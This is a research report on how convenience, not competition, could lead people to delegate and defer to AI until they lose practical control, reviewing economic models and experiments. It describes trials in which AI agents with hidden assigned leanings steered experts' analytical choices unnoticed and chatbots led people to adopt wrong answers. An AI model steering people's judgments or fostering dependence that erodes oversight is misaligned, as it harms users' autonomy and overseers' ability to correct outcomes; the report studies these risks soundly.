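# Convenience as a route to human disempowerment by AI, without competition

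## The question: would people hand over decisions if nobody forced them?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea at length. The scenario requires neither deliberate misuse nor a system that turns against the people who built it, which are the focus of most discussion of catastrophic risk from AI. People could lose control of their societies even if each AI system did roughly what its owner asked.

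Societies serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer institutions openly, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence may matter more: economies, states and cultures have always needed people in order to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably willing to cooperate. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more, and the paper predicts the same of a state that relies on taxing AI profits.

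If machines do the work, that dependence ends. The losses then reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich through automation can use the money to shape law and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks. In the worse one, they cannot secure land, energy or food in an economy in which they are no longer much needed, and they have no way to change it.

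### Where the argument relies on competition

The paper argues that people would let this happen mainly because of competition. Decision-makers at every level will feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will "eventually be displaced by those who do not." Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that cede control to AI, and countries that keep people in charge of defense or economic planning fall behind those that don't. Competition also weakens the remedies, because if only some countries limit AI, the strongest economies may end up where people have the least say.

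This argument is powerful because nobody has to want the result. A manager who sincerely prefers human judgment may still go out of business. But the conclusion depends on how strong the competition is, which Tom Davidson questions in his rough notes, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He argues that a handful of countries and companies would lead in AI, and that the few dozen people who run them have selfish reasons not to lose control. He guesses that the pressure to compete would not outweigh those reasons, provided that AI systems are truthful and do what their owners want, because so small a group could coordinate. He expects power to concentrate among a few people rather than slip away from everyone.

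Even if Davidson is right about competition, part of the original argument survives, because several of the pressures Kulveit and colleagues list don't depend on it. Few people can get unlimited patience, affection and understanding from other people, but AI can supply all three on demand. It can also provide tutoring and therapy on a scale that human providers cannot. People already use AI stories, songs and pictures that fall short of the best human work, because they cost little and suit the individual. Even a ministry with no competitors could find AI attractive because it works through the night, costs less than officials in the long run and, if its operators can control it, doesn't take bribes or build its own power base.

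*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) goes further and attributes disempowerment almost entirely to cost. In its account, institutions come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people lack the expertise and standing to contest the machines' decisions. The core claim does not involve competition. It is a conjecture about how institutions behave, and whether they behave that way when nothing threatens them is an empirical question.

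### A test for rivalry

Convenience means any advantage in effort, time, price or personal preference that a person or institution gets from delegating and that does not depend on keeping up with a rival. Rivalry means that an actor loses out by not delegating when others do. Most real decisions have several motives, and one way to separate them is to ask whether the actor would still delegate if nobody else's use of AI could make it worse off.

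A woman who lets an assistant answer her sister's messages because she is tired in the evenings would do so even if nobody else had an assistant, so her reason is convenience. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, describes a similar habit among users who kept asking for the next romantic message and seemed to send it nearly word for word. Their reason is less clear, because someone on a dating app may well suspect that rivals have help too and feel pressure to keep up.

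Suppose an insurer lets AI settle claims because a competitor has done so and cut its prices. The insurer would keep its claims staff if the competitor's AI could not harm its business, so its reason for delegating is rivalry. Another insurer might sign the same contract with the same supplier because it wants to save on wages, whatever its competitors do, and its reason would be convenience. The test classifies reasons for delegating, and one firm can have both kinds.

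A harder case is a man who wants to phone his doctor for an appointment but can't, because nearly all the other patients use an AI app and the clinic now takes appointments only through it. Nobody is competing with him, but other people's use of the app has left him worse off, so his choice to use it does not count as pure convenience. This is network pressure, the growing disadvantage of not using a technology once most others use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect it in culture and social life, and compare it to already needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

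Network pressure is a borderline case because the other patients may each have chosen the app simply for convenience. Free choices by early users can leave later ones with hardly any choice, even without any competition. The case of the man at the clinic is therefore evidence that convenience can lead to compulsion, but not that people left to themselves want to delegate.

### Delegation, deference and disempowerment

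In this report, delegation means letting a machine make a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. Deference means adopting the machine's answer or preference while keeping the formal right to decide.

"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual influence over what happens. In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate can recommend one. The boss learns the value of the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the boss knows the options, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she accepts an informed subordinate's recommendation, as long as their interests overlap enough, because choosing without information would be worse. The subordinate therefore effectively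 decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the boss learns the options' value 20 percent of the time and the subordinate 90 percent, the subordinate effectively makes 72 percent of the decisions, even though the boss keeps the formal right to make them all.

The formula still works well when the subordinate is an AI adviser. The adviser's influence grows when it improves, and also when the person stops looking into things. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that can only talk. Such a system "becomes an actor at the rate its user stops second-guessing it," and its own answers help to set that rate. So even if a safety check before launch shows that no single answer can do much harm, the amount of harm an answer can do will change as people use the system.

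None of this amounts to disempowerment yet. Disempowerment is the loss of practical ability to shape, contest and revise consequential decisions, and it is permanent when people have no realistic way to restore that ability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment. People who delegate may keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They can retain control without supervising every action or understanding every component. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Long dependence may show that influence is low without showing whether people can regain it.

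Deference is often harmless, as when children follow their parents' guidance. Sharma and colleagues define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest but has little time asks an AI to draft her comment on a plan to clear it. A faithful draft just saves her time, but if the draft misstates her position, she is disempowered in that instance, even though she can still write a comment herself.

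Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over its use. A navigator who uses GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars still reaches port, and Sharma and colleagues do not count that as disempowerment. They would count the loss of a skill that a person needs to see the world accurately, to judge it, or to act on her values. For a whole society, though, the forgotten skill would matter a good deal if GPS failed and no crew anywhere could use a sextant. A definition built for single conversations cannot settle whether a society has been disempowered, because each individual can be well served and well informed while nobody keeps the means to run things differently.

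### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that comfort could disempower people without any competition is more than a century old. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each alone in a room with buttons for food, music, medicine and conversation. A single Machine serves the whole world, so no rival society presses anyone to use it. People grow to dislike travel and first-hand experience. Knowledge of the Machine is split among specialists until nobody understands all of it. When the music starts to sound wrong and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain and then get used to it. Eventually the equipment that repairs the Machine breaks down, the Machine stops, and those who depend on it die.

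Theodore Kaczynski made a more explicit statement in a 35,000-word essay against industrial society. Kaczynski, a mathematician who had taught at Berkeley, sent 16 bombs across the United States between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and wounding 23, by Time's count. The Washington Post (1995) printed the essay with the support of the FBI, which hoped a reader would recognize the author, and his brother did. Kaczynski died in custody in 2023.

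In one passage of the essay, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. He predicts that people will drift into dependence on them, without deliberately surrendering power or having it seized. As society grows more complex, people will leave more decisions to machines "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones." Eventually the decisions that keep the system running will become too complex for humans to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This argument involves no competitors. Elsewhere, the essay also describes network pressure, in which a technology that is optional at first may not stay optional because society rearranges itself until people can hardly function without it.

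The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found it there and reprinted it in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but acknowledged some merit in the reasoning of this passage. He then quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reaches a similar end through competitive displacement rather than drift. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live.

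Kaczynski offers no evidence that people would gradually hand over their decisions. He assumes they will delegate a decision if machines get better results, but people may also care about deciding for themselves. He also assumes they will keep delegating past the point where they could take the decisions back.

### The proposed process

Without competition, a convenient choice would have to lead to a loss of control through several steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that, for pathways of this kind, evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. First, a person or institution gives a machine some decision because that saves effort or money, or because the answers are good. People then start to defer to the machine on matters they still formally decide. Because it is usually right, they monitor it less (automation complacency) and follow its output instead of finding and weighing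 evidence themselves (automation bias). Delegation becomes the default, and it persists because people tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing (the default effect). Unused skills fade, and it takes more retraining, staff, records and time to start making the decision again, with worse results in the meantime. If this happens across enough of society, including the courts, legislatures and agencies through which people would normally correct a mistake, they may keep the formal right to decide but have no practical way to use it.

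## The choice to delegate: effort saved against the wish to decide

The choice to delegate depends on more than the better results that Kaczynski expected from machines. Deciding takes effort, using a machine also has drawbacks, and many people like to make up their own minds. A short formula can combine these considerations for someone with no rivals.

### A rule for delegating

Suppose a woman has a decision to make, and deciding well rather than badly is worth *S* dollars to her. She decides well with probability *pH*, and an AI does so with probability *pA*. Deciding takes time and effort she values at *cH* dollars. Using the AI takes *cA* dollars' worth of money and effort, which covers its price, the trouble of explaining what she wants and any checking she does. She also places a value *v* on making the decision herself, whatever the outcome.

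If she decides for herself, she can expect a benefit of *pH* × *S* − *cH* + *v*. If she delegates, she can expect *pA* × *S* − *cA*. She therefore does better by delegating when

(*pH* − *pA*) × *S* < *cH* − *cA* − *v*

The left side is the loss she expects from using a worse decision-maker. The right side is the effort she saves, minus the value she places on deciding for herself. The rule includes no competitor, so any delegation it predicts comes from convenience, not rivalry.

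Suppose, for illustration, that she decides well 90 percent of the time and the AI 88 percent. Her effort is worth $5 per decision, the AI costs 10 cents, and she values deciding for herself at $1. Before counting the AI's extra mistakes, delegating gains her $3.90, and dividing that by the accuracy gap of 0.02 gives $195. She will use the slightly worse AI for every decision with less than $195 at stake. If the AI improves to 89.5 percent, the limit rises to $780.

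Once the AI is better than she is, only a large *v* can stop her from delegating. With the AI at 92 percent and $1,000 at stake, deciding for herself would cost her $20 in expected results and $4.90 in effort, so she would keep the decision only if *v* were more than $24.90. If *v* stays at $10 whatever the stakes, she keeps decisions worth less than $255, such as what to have for lunch, and delegates larger ones, such as which mortgage to take, because the AI's advantage grows with the stakes.

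The rule assumes that she knows the probabilities, but in practice she acts on her beliefs about them. It covers deliberate choices but not advice that people adopt without noticing. It also treats each decision separately, although *pH* may fall if she stops practicing.

### Avoiding mental effort

Psychologists and economists long assumed that people try to avoid mental effort. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, knew of no direct test of this idea, so they ran six experiments. In the first, 43 people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a number in blue or purple. If the number was blue, they had to say whether it was below five; if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the color matched the previous card nine times out of ten, so people could usually keep doing the same task.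 In the other it matched only one time in ten, so they usually had to switch.

Nobody told the participants about this difference. On average they chose the easier deck 68 percent of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. The experimenters had told them the session would last an hour, so they had no reason to think the easier deck would let them leave early. Avoiding mistakes doesn't fully explain the preference either, because the 14 people who made errors at a higher rate with the easier deck still chose it 80 percent of the time. Twelve people said afterwards that they had never noticed a difference between the decks, yet they chose the easier one 71 percent of the time. People can evidently come to favor the easier option without weighing it up.

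*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a similar figure, 65 percent, in a much larger group of about 800 people. People with higher IQ scores avoided effort somewhat more, which counts against the idea that only those who find thinking hard will want to delegate it. But in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, which took account of each person's skill and offered two fairly close levels of difficulty, participants were roughly indifferent overall, and some preferred the harder task.

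These experiments are good evidence that *cH* is usually above zero. They don't establish how large it is, and we can't infer from a card game how much accuracy people would give up on a decision they cared about.

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, tested something closer to real delegation. They had 73 students carry out 16 website-management tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the program's usual menus and buttons. A second group could also ask an AI assistant to do the tasks, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The assistant saved students effort, in that they clicked, scrolled and changed pages less, but they did not finish significantly faster.

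The rule predicts that people will be warier of delegating to an unreliable AI when more is at stake. In the study by Dizon and colleagues, however, students did not systematically avoid delegating riskier operations such as deletions. This is a weak test because the posts and users existed only for the study, so a student who deleted the wrong one lost nothing. About half the variation in how much students used the assistant came from differences between individuals. If that holds elsewhere, a single typical value of *cH* or *v* will describe few people well.

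### Paying to keep control

Economists have measured *v* by giving people a chance to earn more if they give up control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants also estimated how likely each bet was to pay off. Based on those estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time if they had cared only about money, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control.

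The estimates matter because, from the outside, overconfidence looks just like a wish for control. In an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20 percent more likely to choose control than people who want only money and have accurate beliefs. Overconfidence explained part of the difference, but 34 percent of it could be explained only by a wish for control. A person who learns that the AI is better than she is may lose her overconfidence and still want to decide.

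Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Each option amounted to a gamble, and participants later valued the same two gambles without any right to decide. Most had accepted a less valuable gamble to keep control.

If *v* is a percentage of what people expect to earn, it grows with the stakes and discourages delegation far more than a fixed $1 would. If we ignore effort, the woman who decides well 90 percent of the time and will give up 8 percent of her expected earnings for control will delegate only to an AI that decides well about 98 percent of the time. If she will give up 15 percent, she won't delegate even to a perfect AI. But for a decision she gets right only 60 percent of the time, she will delegate to an AI that gets it right 71 percent of the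 time, even if she will give up 15 percent for control. Such a *v* would therefore mostly discourage people from delegating decisions they already make well. This calculation extrapolates far from a result about quiz questions, and the alternative in that experiment was another person, not a machine.

Some evidence suggests that people have the same preference with AI. In an experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people could negotiate with help from an AI that advised them, coached them or acted for them. They gained most when the AI acted for them, but only 19 percent preferred this, while 44 percent preferred the adviser. The adviser left them with more of the thinking, but those who liked it said they valued staying in control.

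The researchers call this a control premium, but some of it may be distrust. One participant who rejected the AI altogether wrote, "I don't trust AI bots." That is a belief about *pA*, which could change if the participant saw the AI's results, whereas a real wish to decide would remain.

It may also take very little control to satisfy people. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that forecast far better than they did unless they could influence the forecast slightly. If a slight adjustment is enough, a person can give up nearly all her real authority and still feel that the decision was hers. Her *v* might look large when measured against an AI that takes full control, but a company could get around it by adding a slider that lets her make small adjustments.

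### Avoiding blame

For some decisions *v* is negative, because people would rather someone else made them. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied one reason why. They put students in groups of four with 20 points to divide. The first player could give everyone five points, or take nine, give nine to the second player and leave one each for the other two. She could also pass the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. In some groups, one of the two remaining players could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

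Only 17 percent of first players delegated the choice when nobody could punish, compared with 56 percent when punishment was possible. Each figure comes from only about 35 first players, but the difference is large, and delegating protected them from punishment. A first player who chose the unfair split herself received an average punishment of 4.27 points. If she delegated and the second player chose it, she received only 1.31 points and the second player received 3.96. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, first players delegated 53 percent of the time in the first half and 66 percent in the second.

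Delegating to a machine may deflect less blame than delegating to a person. In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerized die that had a 40 percent chance of picking the unfair split. When it did, she received 2.98 points of punishment, compared with 4.64 when she chose that split herself. Delegating to the die reduced her punishment by less than delegating to a human second player had. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that people shift blame even to an intermediary who can choose only between two unfair outcomes, but not in the same way to one who merely starts a random draw.

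An AI that considers a case and gives reasons seems more like a person making a choice than a die does. People might therefore put more of the blame on it, though neither experiment tested this. Fear of blame could easily matter as much as effort. In the earlier example, if that fear changed *v* from $1 to −$2, the woman would use the 88 percent AI for stakes of up to $345 instead of $195. People can also have this motive without facing competition. An official who has to refuse someone a benefit may be glad to let a machine do it, even if no other agency uses one.

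### Aversion and appreciation

Whether people delegate also depends on how good they think the machine is, and early research gave conflicting results. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake became less willing to rely on it, even when it still did better than humans. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile the two, whose researchers proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision doesn't need to be personalized.

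Two other meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found a small aversion on average. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analyzed 287 results from 119,358 people and found that participants responded 0.15 standard deviations less favorably to AI than to a human in the same role. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) put the gap at 0.21, using 440 results from 76,142 people, and argued that resistance is often an artifact of how researchers study it. Results varied widely around these averages. The middle half of Li and colleagues' results ranged from an aversion of 0.43 to a preference for AI of 0.26.

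Li and colleagues also estimated that acceptance was 0.48 standard deviations higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans. It was 0.34 lower when the AI acted instead of advising, 0.20 lower for moral decisions and 0.23 lower for tasks that involved sensitive personal data. It was 0.36 higher when people could earn extra for doing well, which fits the rule if they thought the AI would help them do better.

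People saw the AI as more capable in only 21 of the 287 results. The average aversion therefore mostly describes reactions to machines that people had no reason to think better than a human. The rule predicts some reluctance in such cases even when *v* is small. But capability may not overcome every objection. If the effects are additive, an AI that makes a moral decision by itself using someone's private data faces a combined penalty of about 0.77, well above the 0.48 it gains from seeming more capable.

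The experiments in these meta-analyses predate the AI systems of 2026. In more recent work, people often like AI advice at least as much as human advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but this doesn't show that they would have let the AI decide, and neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

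People sometimes prefer AI advice even on moral questions, where the meta-analysis found more resistance. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people who had to choose between AI-written and human-written advice on ethical dilemmas picked the AI's 57 percent of the time. Among members of the public, the figure was nearly 60 percent. Ethics experts and business students also leaned toward the AI's advice, but not by enough to rule out chance.

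By contrast, *Me vs. the machine?* found that people preferred human advice on nine out of ten topics, most strongly on dating. The exception was technology. Participants rated topics in general, without comparing particular pieces of advice. They may dislike the idea of AI advice more than the advice itself, in which case using AI would weaken their objections.

Handing over a whole task is a bigger step than taking advice. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults from April to July 2026. They asked each person how much of nine tasks, drawn from a set of 45, they would want an AI agent to do. In 15 percent of answers people wanted the AI to do the entire task, in 16 percent none of it, and in the rest part of it. All the respondents had used AI and 62 percent had a positive view of it, so the general public may be more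 cautious.

People's willingness to delegate varied clearly by task. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and 25 percent of answers about communication favored full automation, with the AI doing everything. They were least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 10 percent of answers favored full automation and 32 percent favored none. Opinion on personal finance was split, with 17 percent favoring full automation and 19 percent favoring none.

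Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy," in which the AI does much of the work while humans stay involved or keep the final say. Some of their evidence supports this. On a five-point scale, respondents trusted a team of a human and an AI (3.43) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and trusted an AI alone less (3.02). But the researchers also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. People asked it to carry out the task or produce the result in 48 percent of the answers, and explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override its work in only 9 percent. Some may have taken that right for granted, since the question did not ask about it.

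### Whether the wish to decide will last

Many people value deciding for themselves, but this preference seems too weak and uneven to stop delegation in general. It is most likely to stop people from delegating personal matters and activities that they enjoy or see as part of who they are. Few people get that kind of satisfaction from chores such as rebooking a flight. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, respondents wanted less automation when they worried that losing a task would make their lives less fulfilling. Earlier research that they review found that people who publish text written by AI feel less ownership of it, and that some young professionals feel less accomplished when ChatGPT removes the challenge from their work.

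Other kinds of reluctance seem likely to shrink. In the survey, trust in the AI had the strongest link with wanting automation. Each extra point of trust went with nearly half a point more desired automation, on a five-point scale. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of it automated, though this may be partly because people who like AI are more likely to try it. Mahmud et al., in *Decoding algorithm appreciation*, found a similar pattern among 327 people. Greater familiarity with algorithms went with more trust in them, and more trust went with more appreciation. Familiarity with the task itself made no significant difference.

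Acceptance has also risen over time. Li and colleagues estimate an increase of 0.02 standard deviations a year, and at that pace an average aversion of 0.15 would disappear in seven or eight years. This projection is rough because the estimate compares studies by publication date and does not follow the same people as they get used to AI. Developers can also speed up the change. Li and colleagues looked for features that designers can adjust to increase acceptance, and *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion.

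Most of this evidence is about trust, which affects *pA* and not *v*. A person can come to believe that an AI is excellent and still want to plan her own wedding. None of these studies tracked the wish to decide separately from trust over several years, so it is uncertain whether *v* fades with familiarity. But people may delegate more even if *v* doesn't fade. As *pA* rises, there are fewer important decisions in which a fixed *v* outweighs the advantage of delegating.

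In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that no reward can make up for losing one's autonomy, which under the rule would make *v* unlimited. Yet Krook expects people to delegate, even to an AI that acts in their best interests, because deciding for themselves will only bring worse outcomes. Both views can be right, since Krook is concerned with control over a whole life, while the rule applies to one decision at a time. Someone who would never let an AI run her life may still value making any particular decision herself at about a dollar.

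## Deference: when the person still decides but the machine's view prevails

Someone can refuse to let an AI make a decision and still end up adopting its view. Suppose a head teacher who would never let an AI order a reading program for her school asks one for advice. It names three programs, compares them on price and test scores, and recommends the second for reasons she finds convincing. She signs the order. She was free to choose any program, but the AI selected the ones she considered and the criteria she used to compare them, and it supplied the reasons she will give the school's governors.

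An AI adviser can gain real authority just by answering quickly. The head teacher might have phoned two other schools, but she has little reason to once a good answer is on her screen. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model knows when she is uninformed, but the head teacher may not, because she has read a page of sensible reasons. If she believes she weighed the options herself, her wish to decide won't stop the AI's view from prevailing.

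### A trial in which a coin set the adviser's opinion

This kind of influence is hard to measure because when a person and an AI agree, the AI may have persuaded her, or both may have seen the better option. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic released in October 2026, avoided this problem by using a coin flip to set the AI's opinion.

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what causes what, spent about an hour analyzing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the task, a fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members. Its board would expand the service only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but the board had not defined productivity.

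*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices the analysts faced. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. They could compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels of output after adjusting for other differences. They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and count every farm equally or give big producers more weight. A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. But according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to put it above or below the board's threshold.

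A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each analyst and each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. Another coin flip determined its view on the final recommendation.

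The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 percent of analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favored it than if the agent favored the alternative. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

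In 77 percent of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, so there was often no opinion to change. In 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose differently, so it could settle the decision by making the case for only one side, even if everything it wrote was honest.

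The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favored it, but a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if the agent had no effect (p = 0.069). The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, though this is even less certain. With 50 people making one recommendation each, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

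The agent may have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices that led to it. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted whether analysts would recommend expanding or ending the service, using only the agent's four leanings, each set by a coin flip. The predictions were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. An analyst who resisted the agent's advice on the last question could still have relied on an estimate that the agent had shaped.

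When they justified their choices afterwards, 77 percent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This is weaker evidence of self-deception than it seems, because analysts justifying a method normally give reasons for it rather than name the colleague who suggested it, and participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. The researchers leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

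People also fail to notice influences on their judgment that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices of houses. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience let those prices sway their valuations as much as students did. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and attributed their valuations to the property's features and their professional judgment.

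### Better work, with someone else's judgment in it

Using the agent seems to have improved the analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious errors of method or coding in 6 percent of analyses done with the agent (about three of 50) and 55 percent of those done without it (six of 11). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. However, only 11 people worked without AI, and 新智元 reports that they had chosen to, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The gap in errors is large enough that the agent probably explains some of it.

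If so, an analyst with no rivals would have good reason to use the agent again. She would finish sooner and make fewer mistakes, but the agent would also settle most of her judgment calls. A colleague checking her work for errors wouldn't notice this, because neither option in those calls was an error.

The trial has several limits. It used a single task with invented data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming, so they had few opinions on the subject to defend. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. Experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much people deferred, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out an effect.

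The biggest difference from ordinary use is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. But agents have leanings even without such instructions. With no assigned view, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, so many analysts using the same model could all lean the same way. An agent with no assigned view might argue less insistently, and the trial did not measure how many people would follow it.

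*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) suggests that some experts resist deferring to AI. Twenty professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they finished less.

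### Adopting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied questions that, unlike the farming decisions, have a right answer. It defines cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. Its three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

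In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people who worked alone (77 percent compared with 65), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

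The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer, with entry to a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether they were right. In every condition, when the AI was right, people did better than they would have alone, and when it was wrong, they did worse.

| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
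|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0%* | 20.4%* |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3%* | 12.1%* |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

*Only people who consulted the AI at least twice.

Time pressure made people less accurate and good advice more valuable, but it did not clearly change how well they told good advice from bad. Frequent users with 30 seconds and correct AI advice did far better than people with unlimited time and no AI.

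Payment and feedback had a bigger effect on deference. People rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they received, up from 20 percent, and accepted slightly more of the correct ones. So they judged the AI's answers better when they had a reason to and could see their mistakes. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Even with both, people were almost 19 points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI.

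People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often. Wheeler and colleagues found that trust also makes people more willing to delegate, so the people who use AI most may be the least likely to catch its errors.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Besides changing people's answers, AI advice can lead them to answer when they should not. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

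In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Across the later experiments, people who had nothing at stake answered correctly 27.5 percent of the time without AI and 9.2 percent with it. Some of those with AI must therefore have given its answer instead of a correct one they already had or could have worked out. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

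Financial incentives helped a little. In the third experiment, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked the AI for advice less often, and the share of questions they declined rose from 2 percent to 8 percent. Without AI, people facing the same payments declined 41 percent. The averages imply that people with AI lost about 6 cents per question and people without it lost about half a cent, while declining every question would have lost them nothing.

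In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it often does in search engines, and people declined to answer about as rarely as when they had to request the AI's answer. This matters for deference because accepting a plausible answer removes the reason to look for evidence or ask another person, which someone who says "I don't know" may still do.

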